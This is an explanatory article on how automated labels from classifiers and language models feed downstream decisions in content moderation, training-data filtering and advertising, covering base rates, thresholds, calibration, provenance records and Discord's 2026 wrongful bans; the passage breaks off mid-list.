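# Automated Labels as Inputs to AI Decisions: How Errors Spread, Stay Hidden and Are Audited

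## How one model's labels become another system's input

An automated label is a category that software assigns to an item, such as "spam" for an email, "explicit" for a photograph or "educational" for a web page. The labeler is the model or rule that assigns the category. Other systems then act on the label. An email program moves the message to another folder, an app covers the photograph with a warning, and a company adds the web page to the training text for its next language model. A downstream system is any model, rule or person that acts on a label without judging the item again. Because it doesn't examine the item, it cannot detect the labeler's mistakes.

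Engineers build systems like this largely to save money. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes selecting factual web pages to train a language model. The developers calculated that running their larger, better classifier on the whole collection would take more than 200,000 hours of processor time, so they first applied filters that needed less computation and passed only about 5% of the collection to the classifier. This cut processor time more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant pages, but the other 5% or so of relevant pages never reached the better classifier.

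Concern about this kind of dependence predates current language models. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) reported on interviews with developers in fields such as cancer detection and loan allocation. Data problems tended to start early, during definition and collection, and to compound as the system was built, often with no clear sign that anything was wrong. Problems caused by changing conditions in the field could take two or three years to appear.

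### Four places where labels feed decisions

In news curation, a label can determine what a journalist reads. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, built a tool that collects articles about AI in journalism every day. A language model extracts possible stories from them and rates each from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness. A reporter who opens only the leads rated 4 or higher will miss any good ones that the model rated lower. In a one-week trial, an active reporter on the beat independently rated a random sample of 20 leads. The model gave a 4 or higher to half of the leads that the reporter considered highly newsworthy, and half of its picks met the reporter's standard. The sample is very small, but it shows that filtering by the model's rating can leave out newsworthy leads.

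*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines 10.6 million labels that the social network Bluesky attached to posts in 2025. For images, a commercial model called Hive returns scores from 0 to 1 for about a hundred visual categories, and fixed rules turn some of those scores into Bluesky labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces the label "self-harm". The app then hides the post, puts a warning over it or shows it with a badge, depending on the label and the user's settings. Human moderators apply other labels, such as "rude", usually hours or days later.

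Developers of language models use labels to choose training text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes this process for FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web pages. A language model, Llama 3, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The developers used most of those scores to train a much smaller classifier, ran the classifier over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and kept the pages that scored 3 or higher, about 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained on the filtered pages scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on the unfiltered pages.

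That example has two labelers, the second trained on the first one's output. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish project that used three. A language model scored about 6,000 documents, a mid-sized classifier learned from those scores, and a third, very fast classifier learned from some 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions that had accumulated in the process. The fast classifier agreed with the mid-sized one on 94.4% of a fresh batch. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the mid-sized classifier had matched the language model's exact score only 70.7% of the time, and neither percentage involves a human reader.

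The fourth case is the monitoring of AI services. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it ran automated classifiers on users' requests to detect dangerous biology. If a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Opus 5 is the fallback, meaning the substitute action or model that takes over when a labeler flags an item or a component fails. Someone whose harmless question is flagged gets the weaker model too. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this and deliberately drew the boundary wide enough to include some requests that were very likely benign. A false alarm can therefore be an accepted result of the design rather than a malfunction. A retrained classifier later cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

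### From a score to a category

Most of these labelers first produce a number, called a score, and then turn it into a category using a cut-off, called a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page, describes a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is raised to 0.95, even though the model and the emails are the same.

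Raising the threshold generally reduces both the number of items the labeler flags wrongly and the number it flags correctly. There is no general reason to prefer a threshold of 0.5, and Google advises against it if sending a client's email to the spam folder is worse than letting spam into the inbox, or if spam is extremely rare.

After the threshold is applied, the downstream system usually receives only the category. An image that scores 0.95 for self-harm and one that scores 0.02 both fall below the threshold, so neither gets the label. Information is also lost when a label is coarse, meaning that it has few categories and hides differences that matter to a later decision. Bluesky's "self-harm" label covers graphic images, discussions that glorify self-harm and stories that might upset a reader. This is probably good enough for deciding whether to show a warning. It would work badly for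 deciding whom to direct to a crisis line, since a person recounting their own past and a person encouraging others could get the same label. Whether "self-harm" is too coarse depends on the decision, and the people who chose the categories may not have known about that decision.

### A million posts

Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 posts for harm, and 1% of them are harmful. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all items that truly belong to the category. The labeler flags 90% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones.

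| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 (caught) | 49,500 (false alarms) | 58,500 |
| Passed | 1,000 (missed) | 940,500 (rightly passed) | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of items truly in the category that the labeler flags, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of items outside the category that it flags, here 49,500 of 990,000, or 5%. Both are fractions of a column total, while precision is a fraction of the top row's total. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly in the category, here 9,000 of 58,500, or 15.4%, so more than five in six flagged posts are harmless.

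People often expect a figure near 90% at this point, because they read recall backwards, as if "90% of harmful posts get a flag" meant "90% of flagged posts are harmful". The base rate separates the two:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%. If 10% of posts were harmful, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 66.7%. If one post in a thousand were harmful, precision would fall below 2%. A vendor's precision figure for a labeler is therefore of little use to a buyer without the base rate behind it.

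Accuracy, the share of all items the labeler gets right, is even less helpful. It is 94.95% here, but a labeler that passed every post would reach 99% and catch nothing. Google uses the same 1% case to warn against relying on accuracy when a category is rare.

How useful the labeler in the table is depends on who uses it. An app that hides every flagged post would hide 5.5 harmless posts for each harmful one, which would anger its users. A company that wants clean training text would look at the bottom row. It would keep 941,500 posts, cutting the harmful share from 1% to about 0.1%, and might well accept losing 5% of the harmless posts in exchange.

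People have to check posts to learn which are truly harmful, information that the table takes as given. They compare an automated label with a reference label, which is a more careful judgment, usually made by a human. To build an audit sample, they draw a set of items by a known random procedure and give them reference labels. Singh and colleagues needed two such samples for Bluesky. To estimate precision, they judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. To find unsafe posts that the labeler had missed, they also judged 1,000 posts from the network at large. They found 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky had labeled 6, a recall of 22.2%.

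Bluesky's service errs in the opposite direction from the imaginary platform's. It is usually right when it applies a label, but it seems to miss most of what it should catch. The recall figure is rough because it rests on only 27 posts. The reference labels are also open to dispute, because the researchers judged replies without seeing the posts they answered. They agreed with Bluesky on 71.5% of labeled replies, compared with 90.9% of posts that opened a thread, and some of that gap may be the researchers' own error.

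Singh and colleagues also could not establish whether Bluesky still used exactly the image rules it published in 2024. A provenance record would settle this by storing the labeler, version and threshold that produced each label, along with the date.

### When a wrong label matters

A wrong label disagrees with the truth or, in practice, with a good reference label. A wrong decision is an action that would have been different if the label had been right. Many wrong labels cause no wrong decision. For example, FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that its classifier scores 3 or higher, so a page that deserves a 5 but gets a 4 is still kept, while the same one-point error removes a page that deserves a 3 but gets a 2.

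In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, when it should have barely changed. However, the decision to keep or drop a page changed for only about 7% of them.

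Labeling errors can also have little effect on aggregate results. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used a language model to sort historical examples of the English verb "consider" by grammatical pattern. Correcting every error in a checked set of 1,428 examples would have changed the patterns' proportions by at most 0.11 percentage points. The errors were few and scattered over the decades, so they could hardly create a false trend.

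A filter with a low overall error rate can still discard valuable pages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compares a small classifier with one sixteen times its size. The two had similar classification scores but ranked pages differently, especially those that the large classifier rated highest. Adding these pages to the training text produced the most consistent gains on tests, which means that the small classifier had been rejecting valuable material. A separate check of pages known to help with factual questions found that filters had discarded 24%. Another 41% had never entered the collection, so labeling errors did not cause their absence.

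An error spreads when one wrong label reaches several decisions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that after a flag, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. The checks also cover files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a flag. One false alarm over a search result can therefore weaken every later reply. On the imaginary platform, a wrongly flagged post might disappear from feeds, be left out of a training set and be counted in a monthly report that puts harmful posts at 5.85% of the total when the true share is 1%. Each of these consequences comes directly from the label, so someone can repair the damage by correcting the label and rerunning the three systems.

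An error grows when later stages use it to produce new claims or labels. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example from financial analysis, where several language models work in sequence and each receives only the previous model's text. The first model states a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise over the year, which is also false and would remain in the text even if someone corrected the first figure. Errors in labels can spread in the same way. If the imaginary platform trained its next labeler on the 58,500 flagged posts as examples of harm, about 85% of the examples would be harmless, and the new labeler would make mistakes on posts that the old one had never processed. How fast such errors multiply depends on the number of stages and on what each one passes along.

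A system can also make bad decisions when the labels it receives are correct. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, was built using a pipeline with several automated steps. In one branch, faulty output from the early steps raised the error rate of a later judging step from 31.41% to 47.45%. Yet items with faulty input accounted for only 15.73% of the later step's errors, measured in words. The rest came from items with correct input, so fixing the early labels would not have prevented them.

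## Tracing every system that acts on a label

A bad decision can come from a wrong label or from the system that used it, and an engineer can't tell which without knowing what systems use the label. The first task is therefore to list those systems. An audit's figures are hard to interpret without this list. For example, a false alarm rate of 5% is a nuisance if a flag only puts a warning over a post, but a serious problem if it also suspends the author.

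For each label, the list should answer five questions:

1. What is the label, and what values can it take?
2. Who produces it? This may be a model, a fixed rule or a moderator, and some team is responsible for each.
3. Who reads it? Reports and people count as well as software.
4. What does each reader do when it finds a flag, and when it finds nothing?
5. How does someone reverse that action, and has anyone tried?

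The search can start with the program that produces the label. Its code shows every place where it writes the label, such as a database, a log or a message to another program, and the access records of those places show what has read it. The records should go back far enough to include jobs that run only once a month. If a program that reads the label turns it into something new, such as a count or a set of training examples, the search starts again from that output.

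It also helps to take ten posts that the platform recently hid and ten accounts that it recently suspended, and trace each action back to the label behind it. If any action leads to a label or system that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete.

### Undeclared consumers

The systems that read a label are the hardest part to list, because a system can start using a label without its producer knowing. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls such systems "undeclared consumers". A model's predictions often end up in a shared file or log, and engineers with a deadline will use the most convenient signal. Unless something restricts access, they don't have to tell anyone.

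The trouble usually starts when the producer changes the model, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose a staffing team on the imaginary platform has noticed that one flagged post in 6.5 is harmful. It estimates the number of harmful posts caught by dividing the number of flags by 6.5. With 58,500 flags, this gives the right answer, 9,000. The labeler's developers, who don't know about this calculation, then halve the false alarm rate to 2.5%. The labeler still catches 9,000 harmful posts, but it now produces only 33,750 flags, so the staffing team's estimate falls by 42%, to about 5,200.

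*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and still counts undeclared consumers among the current problems. In one example, a model rates the sentiment of customers' messages so that a support team can sort them, and a marketing team reuses the ratings without telling anyone. An update then changes how the model splits up text, and the marketing team's reports go wrong without any error message. In another example, developers move a model's threshold so that it misses fewer departing customers, which disrupts advertising campaigns that used the old threshold to group customers. The examples explain how such failures happen, but neither is a documented incident, so they don't show how common the failures are. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also considers the 2015 problems relevant to language models,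 but notes that the original list predates much of the software now built around them.

The main remedy Sculley and colleagues propose is restricting access. If every reader has to ask for permission, the requests form a list of readers. They also describe a tool in which engineers annotate each source of data, so that software can check the annotations and follow a chain of dependencies to its end. Ordinary programming tools already do this for code, but someone has to build the equivalent for data. Even then, a person with permission can download the labels into a spreadsheet and email it to a colleague. An auditor may find that colleague by working backwards from actions, but not by checking the access records.

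### What a provenance record must hold

Even when a label's uses are all known, some of them can misinterpret what it records. *SoK* (Huang and Yang, 2026) found this in research on encrypted internet traffic, which uses models to infer what an app or a person is doing from features such as packet size and direction. The labels in one widely used dataset, CSTNET-TLS1.3, are the names of the servers that devices contacted. The paper that released the dataset described the task as identifying applications, and later papers used the same labels to identify websites. But an application can contact many servers, and a server can serve many applications, so identifying a server is a different task from identifying an application.

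Huang and Yang examined 23 pairings of a dataset with a task that researchers had claimed it supported. In eight, the task did not match what the labels recorded. In nine, it matched only at a coarser level, for example for a whole browsing session but not for each connection in it. In the remaining six, it matched fully. The sample covers published research datasets, so the proportions may differ inside companies. The cause would be the same, though, because a label such as "malicious" does not include information about how to interpret it.

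Their solution is a provenance record with ten fields, including the evidence for the label, what the label denotes, the unit the evidence applies to, and how the label was passed from that unit to each item. The last two can strongly affect how consistent the labels are. Using one dataset of 123,000 connection records, Huang and Yang changed only how they assigned labels. They first gave each connection the label of the site visit it belonged to, then labeled each connection from its own evidence. Among the 73,373 records of connections to outside parties, a normalized measure of how often indistinguishable traffic carried conflicting labels fell from 0.42 to 0.017. Inherited labels could cause the same problem on a social platform if a moderator marked a thread as harmful and software copied the mark onto every reply, including those that objected to the harm.

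A platform that labels posts continuously can record fewer than ten fields, but it needs the labeler's version and threshold. Sculley and colleagues warn that a threshold set by hand may become invalid when the model behind it changes. A score of 0.8 from version 3 may be much stronger evidence of harm than 0.8 from version 4, and the label "harmful" alone doesn't show the difference. The date the labeler ran is just as useful after a failure. If engineers learn that a faulty version was running from September 14 to 17, they can find the labels from those four days instead of having to suspect every label.

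The record should also describe the population checked, meaning all the items the labeler checked before anyone selected or discarded any. None of the 14 dataset entries that Huang and Yang audited gave enough information to count that population. The imaginary platform's labeler checked all million posts. If it had checked only posts that users reported, the base rate would probably have been much higher, and the precision would have been different too.

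Finally, the record has to show what a missing value means. A post with no flag may have passed the check, or the labeler may never have scored it. Suppose an outage leaves another 40,000 posts unscored, and the database stores no value for them or for posts that passed. At a base rate of 1%, about 400 of the unscored posts are harmful. A team that collects unflagged posts as training text would get 981,500 posts instead of 941,500, an increase of 4%, but the number of harmful ones would rise by 40%, from 1,000 to 1,400. Storing "not scored" as a separate value would let the team exclude these posts.

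Some recent projects already keep records of this kind. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (2026) concerns mathematical models for rescheduling trains. With each label, it stores the label's confidence, its source (a rule, a classifier or a person) and the versions of the classifier, vocabulary and data in use at the time. *Open-Qwen-Music* (2026) keeps similar records for descriptions of songs. It doesn't treat missing evidence as a "no", and each record lists which kinds of training the song is suitable for and why. A field like this last one could have warned the marketing team in the example above.

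For older labels, someone will have to reconstruct the record, and the sources may disagree. One of Huang and Yang's datasets had 41 categories in the released files but 40 in its paper, so they kept both numbers. When no public source gave the answer for a field, they marked it as unrecoverable, which is safer than guessing.

### Copies that outlive a correction

Correcting a label in the main database doesn't correct the copies. A cache, a temporary copy that saves a program from repeating lookups, may keep the old value for minutes or days. A training file keeps it until someone rebuilds the file, and a published percentage reflects it indefinitely. A model trained on the wrong label may behave differently because of it, even if the model contains no copy of the label.

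Some copies are deliberate. Sculley and colleagues recommend freezing a version of another system's output until someone has checked the next version, which protects the system using it from unexpected changes. Freezing also delays corrections to that output. They acknowledge that frozen copies go stale and that maintaining several versions costs money. The inventory therefore has to note which systems keep a copy, how old it can get and who will replace it.

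*TamilEOT* (2026), a project on detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, shows a simple way to avoid stale results. A person had labeled 197 audio clips as a check on seven other labelers. All seven disagreed with the person on three clips, and a second listen showed that the seven were right. The developers keep corrected judgments in one file and recalculate every later figure from it, so the code contains no outdated numbers. This is easy with 197 clips, but a company that has spent months training a large model can't retrain it for every corrected label. It may have to record the known errors and wait for the next version.

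### The Discord bans of 2026

Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless pictures. Most of the damage came from the connection between the label and the action.

Discord compares uploads with known harmful material and flags those that are similar. Software can do this by reducing each picture to a short code that changes little when someone resizes or compresses it. But an unrelated picture with a similar layout may get a similar code. Discord did not specify its technique when it explained the bans, and users' explanations were guesses.

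Discord explained the bans in a thread on X, which donn copied in full to a discussion forum in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. Discord wrote that it expects false matches, so an employee reviews flagged material before the company acts against anyone. The system is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account instead. Employees then reviewed the pictures and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the system from lifting the bans automatically.

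Discord said it mistakenly banned about 8,200 accounts from May through the week before the statement, plus 200 over the following weekend, July 4 and 5. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, as saying there were about 200 bans that weekend over "grid-like images" and about 8,000 more since May over "other benign images". Discord's figures total about 8,400, and Vishnevskiy's about 8,200.

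In Vishnevskiy's breakdown, pictures of grids, such as chessboards and spreadsheets, account for only about one ban in forty, though headlines such as PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* attribute all the bans to them. An engineer who relied on those headlines might have taught the matching software to recognize chessboards and left almost the whole problem in place.

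The grids brought the problem to light. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, the bans had affected users since at least May, but Discord noticed only after the 200 in one weekend. One user reported being permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgment to July 7. The company said that it had restored everyone and should have caught the problem sooner. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* mentions that X users attached a note to the announcement disputing it, so it is less certain that everyone was restored.

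There were two separate failures. The matching software produced wrong labels, as Discord had expected. If the rest of the system had worked, some 8,000 people would only have been unable to upload pictures until an employee reviewed their case. The bug turned those pauses into bans and then kept the employees' correct decisions from having any effect. More accurate matching would have meant fewer wrongful bans, but anyone it still flagged by mistake would have stayed banned.

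Readers also can't calculate the precision of the matching from these numbers, because Discord published neither the total number of flags nor the number that were right. Eight thousand false matches could be a large or very small share of the flags.

"Cleared by staff" is also a label. An employee applies it, and the account system is supposed to read it and lift the restriction. If Discord had listed this label separately and asked whether the restriction was actually lifted, someone might have thought to compare the accounts that staff had cleared with the accounts that were still banned. No account should have been on both lists, but according to Discord's own description of the bug, thousands would have been.

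### An inventory for the million posts

The tables below apply all this to the imaginary platform. The first describes the label and includes its provenance record.

| Entry | Question it answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What does it record? | "Harmful": yes, no or not scored. "Yes" means a high score, and no person has confirmed it |
| Producer | What assigned it, and who is responsible? | Harm classifier, version 3.2; safety team |
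| Threshold | Which scores count as a flag? | 0.80 and above |
| Date | When did the labeler run? | March 1–31, 2026, as users posted |
| Population | Which items did it check? | 1,000,000 public text posts; no images or private messages |
| Result | How many items got each value? | 58,500 yes; 941,500 no |
| Missing value | What does the absence of a score mean? | An outage left 40,000 further posts unchecked; they are marked "not scored" |
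| Permitted uses | What may readers do with it? | Hide posts, pause accounts for review and filter training text; other uses need the safety team's approval |

The second has a row for each reader.

| Who reads the label? | What does a flag cause? | What copy does the reader keep? | How does someone reverse the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | Hides the post | A cache, for up to an hour | A moderator clears the flag, and the post returns within the hour |
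| Account system | Pauses the author's posting after three flags in a week, until review | The account's status | A moderator clears the author; a nightly check lists cleared authors who are still paused |
| Training-data team | Leaves the post out | A file frozen on April 1 | The team rebuilds the file; models already trained on it don't change |
| Monthly safety report | Adds the post to the count of harmful posts | A published figure, 5.85% | The report's editor recalculates the figure and publishes a correction |
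| Advertising team, found through access records | Keeps advertisements away from the author | A spreadsheet, downloaded weekly | Nobody has a procedure |

The last two rows need attention before anyone audits the labeler. The monthly report treats a high score as proof of harm, which contradicts the first entry in the inventory. The advertising team never asked for approval, and its spreadsheet will keep penalizing authors after moderators clear them. The safety team should either add the advertising team to the permitted readers and set up a way to send it corrections, or cut off its access.

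## Choosing categories, scores and thresholds: ratings of news articles

The imaginary platform applies one threshold, 0.80, and sends the same yes or no to all five readers in its inventory. A mistake has different consequences for each of them, so one threshold is unlikely to suit them all. Whoever designs a label has to decide who sets the threshold, whether readers also get the score, and how fine the categories should be. Companies that rate news articles for advertisers have made these decisions differently, and researchers can compare the results because several of the companies rate the same articles.

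### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose a post has a 60% chance of being harmful. Removing a harmless post costs the platform 10 units, and leaving a harmful post up costs 1. If p is the probability that the post is harmful, the average costs are:

cost of removing = 10 × (1 − p)

cost of leaving = 1 × p

At p = 0.6, removing the post costs 4 on average and leaving it costs 0.6. A system that removes everything above 0.5 would take the post down anyway, at almost seven times the cost of leaving it alone. The two costs are equal when p is 10/11, or about 0.91, so removal pays only above that point. More generally:

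threshold = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act)

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this rule as a theorem. It also shows that judging a labeler by its accuracy means assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. In its survey of papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two.

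The table applies the rule to four uses of the harm label, with invented costs.

| Action | Cost of acting on a harmless post | Cost of missing a harmful post | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Put a warning over it | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Leave it out of training text | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Keep advertisements away from it | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

The post with a 60% chance of harm should stay up with a warning, but without advertisements, and the training-data team should leave it out. No single yes or no can produce that combination. (The monthly report needs no threshold, since adding up the probabilities of all the posts gives an estimate of how many are harmful.)

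The threshold depends only on how many times worse a wrongful removal is than a missed harm, so a team can set it without putting an absolute value on either error. If the team can say only that a wrongful removal is 5 to 20 times as bad, the threshold lies somewhere between 0.83 and 0.95. Posts with scores outside that range get the same decision whatever the exact ratio. Flores and colleagues propose measuring a labeler's performance over such a range, which avoids assuming one exact ratio or averaging over ratios that nobody believes.

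### What a category leaves out

A reader who gets only the category can act on all the flagged posts or none. On the imaginary platform, 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged posts are harmful. With the removal costs above, removing every flagged post would cost 495,000 for the false alarms and 1,000 for the missed posts, while removing nothing would cost 10,000. The moderators would do better to ignore the label, even though it catches 90% of harmful posts. Removing every flagged post is better than removing none only if a missed harmful post costs more than 5.5 times as much as a wrongful removal.

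The probabilities would let the moderators remove only the posts most likely to be harmful, which they could not identify from the category alone. Suppose 4,000 of the flagged posts each have a 95% chance of being harmful. Removing just those would take down 3,800 harmful posts and 200 harmless ones, for a total cost of 8,200, which is lower than the cost of doing nothing.

The damage done by errors also affects which labeler to choose. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. Hu calculates that when 5% or less of the content is harmful, OLMo's errors would do less total damage than those of the other models tested, because most errors are then false alarms.

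That comparison omits the option of flagging nothing. If 1% of posts are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, OLMo would make about 10 errors per 100 posts, while flagging nothing would make 1. Acting on all of OLMo's flags would be worthwhile only if a missed harm were more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures assume that the model's error rates on real posts would match those in the test.

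### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of posts that score 0.6 are harmful, about 90% of posts that score 0.9 are harmful, and so on. The imaginary platform's score is not calibrated. All the flagged posts scored 0.80 or more, but only 15.4% of them are harmful.

One possible cause is the test data. Suppose the developers adjusted the score on a test set in which half the posts were harmful. With the same recall and false alarm rate, 94.7% of the flagged posts in that set would be harmful, so scores above 0.80 would look right. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that a post in the test set is harmful. On the platform, harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If the posts are otherwise similar, the odds fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. A post would need a score of about 0.999 for its probability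 of being harmful to reach the removal threshold of 10/11.

Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident even on the kind of data that developers used to test them. A common correction, temperature scaling, converts each score to the logarithm of its odds, divides by a constant and converts the result back into a score. Developers choose the constant using items with known answers. The best constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

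With a constant of 9.0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. A system with a removal threshold of 0.91 would remove the post before the correction but not after it. Hu reports that the correction changed no decisions, because the tests used a threshold of 0.5 and scores above 0.5 move closer to it without crossing it. The order of the posts also stays the same, so temperature scaling can't correct the ranking of a model that gives harmless posts higher scores than harmful ones.

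### Four ways to pass on a judgment

The simplest label contains only a category. It is easy to store and understand, and it may be enough if there is only one reader, whose tolerance for each kind of error stays the same. But every reader has to use the same threshold, and if the platform discards the scores, it has to run the labeler again whenever someone wants a different one.

Adding a calibrated score lets each reader choose a threshold, but someone must collect human judgments to calibrate the score, and do so again when the model or the base rate changes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that suitable data may not exist when a moderation model is used on unfamiliar kinds of text. Each reader also has to estimate how harmful each kind of error would be for its own purposes, and the provenance record has to include every threshold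 in use. Using the probability as an input to a later model requires further calculations, because the stages' errors may be related.

Finer categories, such as severity levels, indicate how bad the harm from a post is, which a probability of harm does not measure. A classifier may assign a high probability to a mild insult that clearly breaks a rule and a lower one to an ambiguous post that may be a death threat. Raising the probability threshold could then leave the insult flagged but miss the possible threat.

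*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,000 items that people had sorted into five levels of severity. Under a strict policy, everything above "benign" counted as unsafe, and under a loose one, only the top two levels did. The researchers chose a new threshold for each policy, but Qwen3Guard, a moderation model that sorts text into safe and unsafe, still did much worse under the loose one. On users' prompts, its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 83.0 to 67.1. The F1 of the researchers' own model, trained to score severity, fell from 84.0 to 78.3.

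Part of both declines probably comes from the test itself, because the share of unsafe items drops from a half under the strict policy to a quarter under the loose one, and precision tends to drop with it. The difference between the two models is therefore better evidence than either decline alone. The severity scores are also unsuitable for the cost formula, since a severity of 60 out of 100 is not a probability of 60%.

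Severity levels need detailed definitions. *BingoGuard* (2025) defines four levels for each of 11 harmful topics. For invasions of privacy, a general discussion is level 1 and instructions that someone could act on are level 4. People then have to apply these definitions. Ding and colleagues hired six professional annotators and had a language model suggest labels first. This raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90, but they still had many labels to correct, because the model's suggestions matched the human labels for only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses.

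Another way to make categories finer is to ask separate questions. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zefr, a company that rates videos for advertisers, breaks its policies into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol. Fixed rules then combine the answers into a final label. If Zefr keeps the individual answers, each advertiser can combine them in its own way. For example, a brewer has good reason to avoid children's content, which is one of Zefr's risk categories, but a toy company may want it.

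The remaining option is an "unsure" category, which sends an item to a person and requires two thresholds. In the removal example, suppose a review carries a loss of 0.5 and the reviewer is always right. The expected loss is lowest for leaving the post up when the probability of harm is below 0.5, for removing it when the probability is above 0.95, and for review in between. The post with a 60% chance of harm now goes to a reviewer, which reduces the expected loss from 0.6 to 0.5. If a review carried a loss above 0.91, it would never be worthwhile, because the better of the two automatic actions never has a higher expected loss than that.

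Reviewers' time is limited. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They criticize fixed thresholds for ignoring the length of the queue, since every extra post delays the others and harmful posts may stay visible while they wait. Their alternative sends a post to review only if the expected benefit outweighs the added delay. In the example, if a long queue raised the penalty for a review from 0.5 to 0.8, the "unsure" range would shrink from 0.5–0.95 to 0.8–0.92. The platform also has to decide what happens to a post while it waits, which is where Discord's system went wrong.

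In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Zefr, put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. On a simple calculation, a review is worth its cost only if the labeler has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Their formula sets the threshold at 32%, because it adds the cost of errors that slip through and also subtracts the same cost for errors that reviewers catch. This counts errors twice, which may not be what others who use the formula want.

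Human review also helps only if the labeler is unsure about the items it gets wrong. Hu simulated having people review the half of the items each model was least confident about. Among the remaining items, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%.

Recording why a labeler is unsure is useful. Bachar and colleagues use one code for missing evidence, such as an unclear video frame, and another for cases the policy doesn't cover. A senior reviewer can resolve cases of missing evidence, but an unclear policy will keep producing doubtful cases until someone rewrites it. An "unsure" category achieves little if nobody reviews the items in it. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model with a "needs caution" category. One version of the model treats these items as unsafe and the other treats them as safe, so the doubt is lost before anyone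 can act on it.

| What the reader gets | What the reader can do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | Act on every flag or on none | One threshold for everyone |
| Category and calibrated score | Choose a threshold to suit its own costs | Human judgments for calibration, repeated after changes |
| Finer categories | Treat different kinds or degrees of harm differently | Detailed definitions, more human labeling, more disagreement |
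| An "unsure" category | Send doubtful items to a person | Reviewers' time, delays and a rule for items that are waiting |

### How advertising-safety labels reach a news page

Advertisers buy much of their space through automated systems, without seeing the pages where their ads will appear. Brand safety is the practice of keeping ads away from unsuitable content. Providers such as Integral Ad Science (IAS), DoubleVerify and Oracle use software to label articles for subjects such as violence, drugs or crime. An auction for ad space lasts milliseconds, so providers rate most pages in advance and store the results (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining brand safety*).

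Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, describe two routes from the provider to the ad:

1. In an auction, the provider shares its labels with the software that bids for the advertiser. If the article doesn't meet the advertiser's requirements, the software makes no bid. This happens between companies' servers, and outsiders can't see the label.
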